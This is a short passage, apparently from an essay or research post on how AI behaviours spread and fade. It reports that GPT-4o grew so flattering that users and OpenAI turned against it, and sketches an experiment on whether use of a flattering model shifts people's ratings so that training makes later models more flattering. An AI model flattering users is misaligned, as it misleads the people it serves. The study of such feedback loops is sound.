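People can also tire of a behaviour as it becomes common. OpenAI reduced its model's teasers within two weeks, and speakers used "delve" less once it had become a sign of AI writing. GPT-4o became so flattering that users and the company both turned against it. Milder flattery might have lasted much longer, because fewer people would have noticed it.

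Researchers could test the sixth link directly by randomly assigning people to use either a flattering model or a plain one for several months, then having everyone rate the same new answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the people who had used the flattering model rated flattering answers higher than the others did, training on their ratings would make the next model even more flattering.
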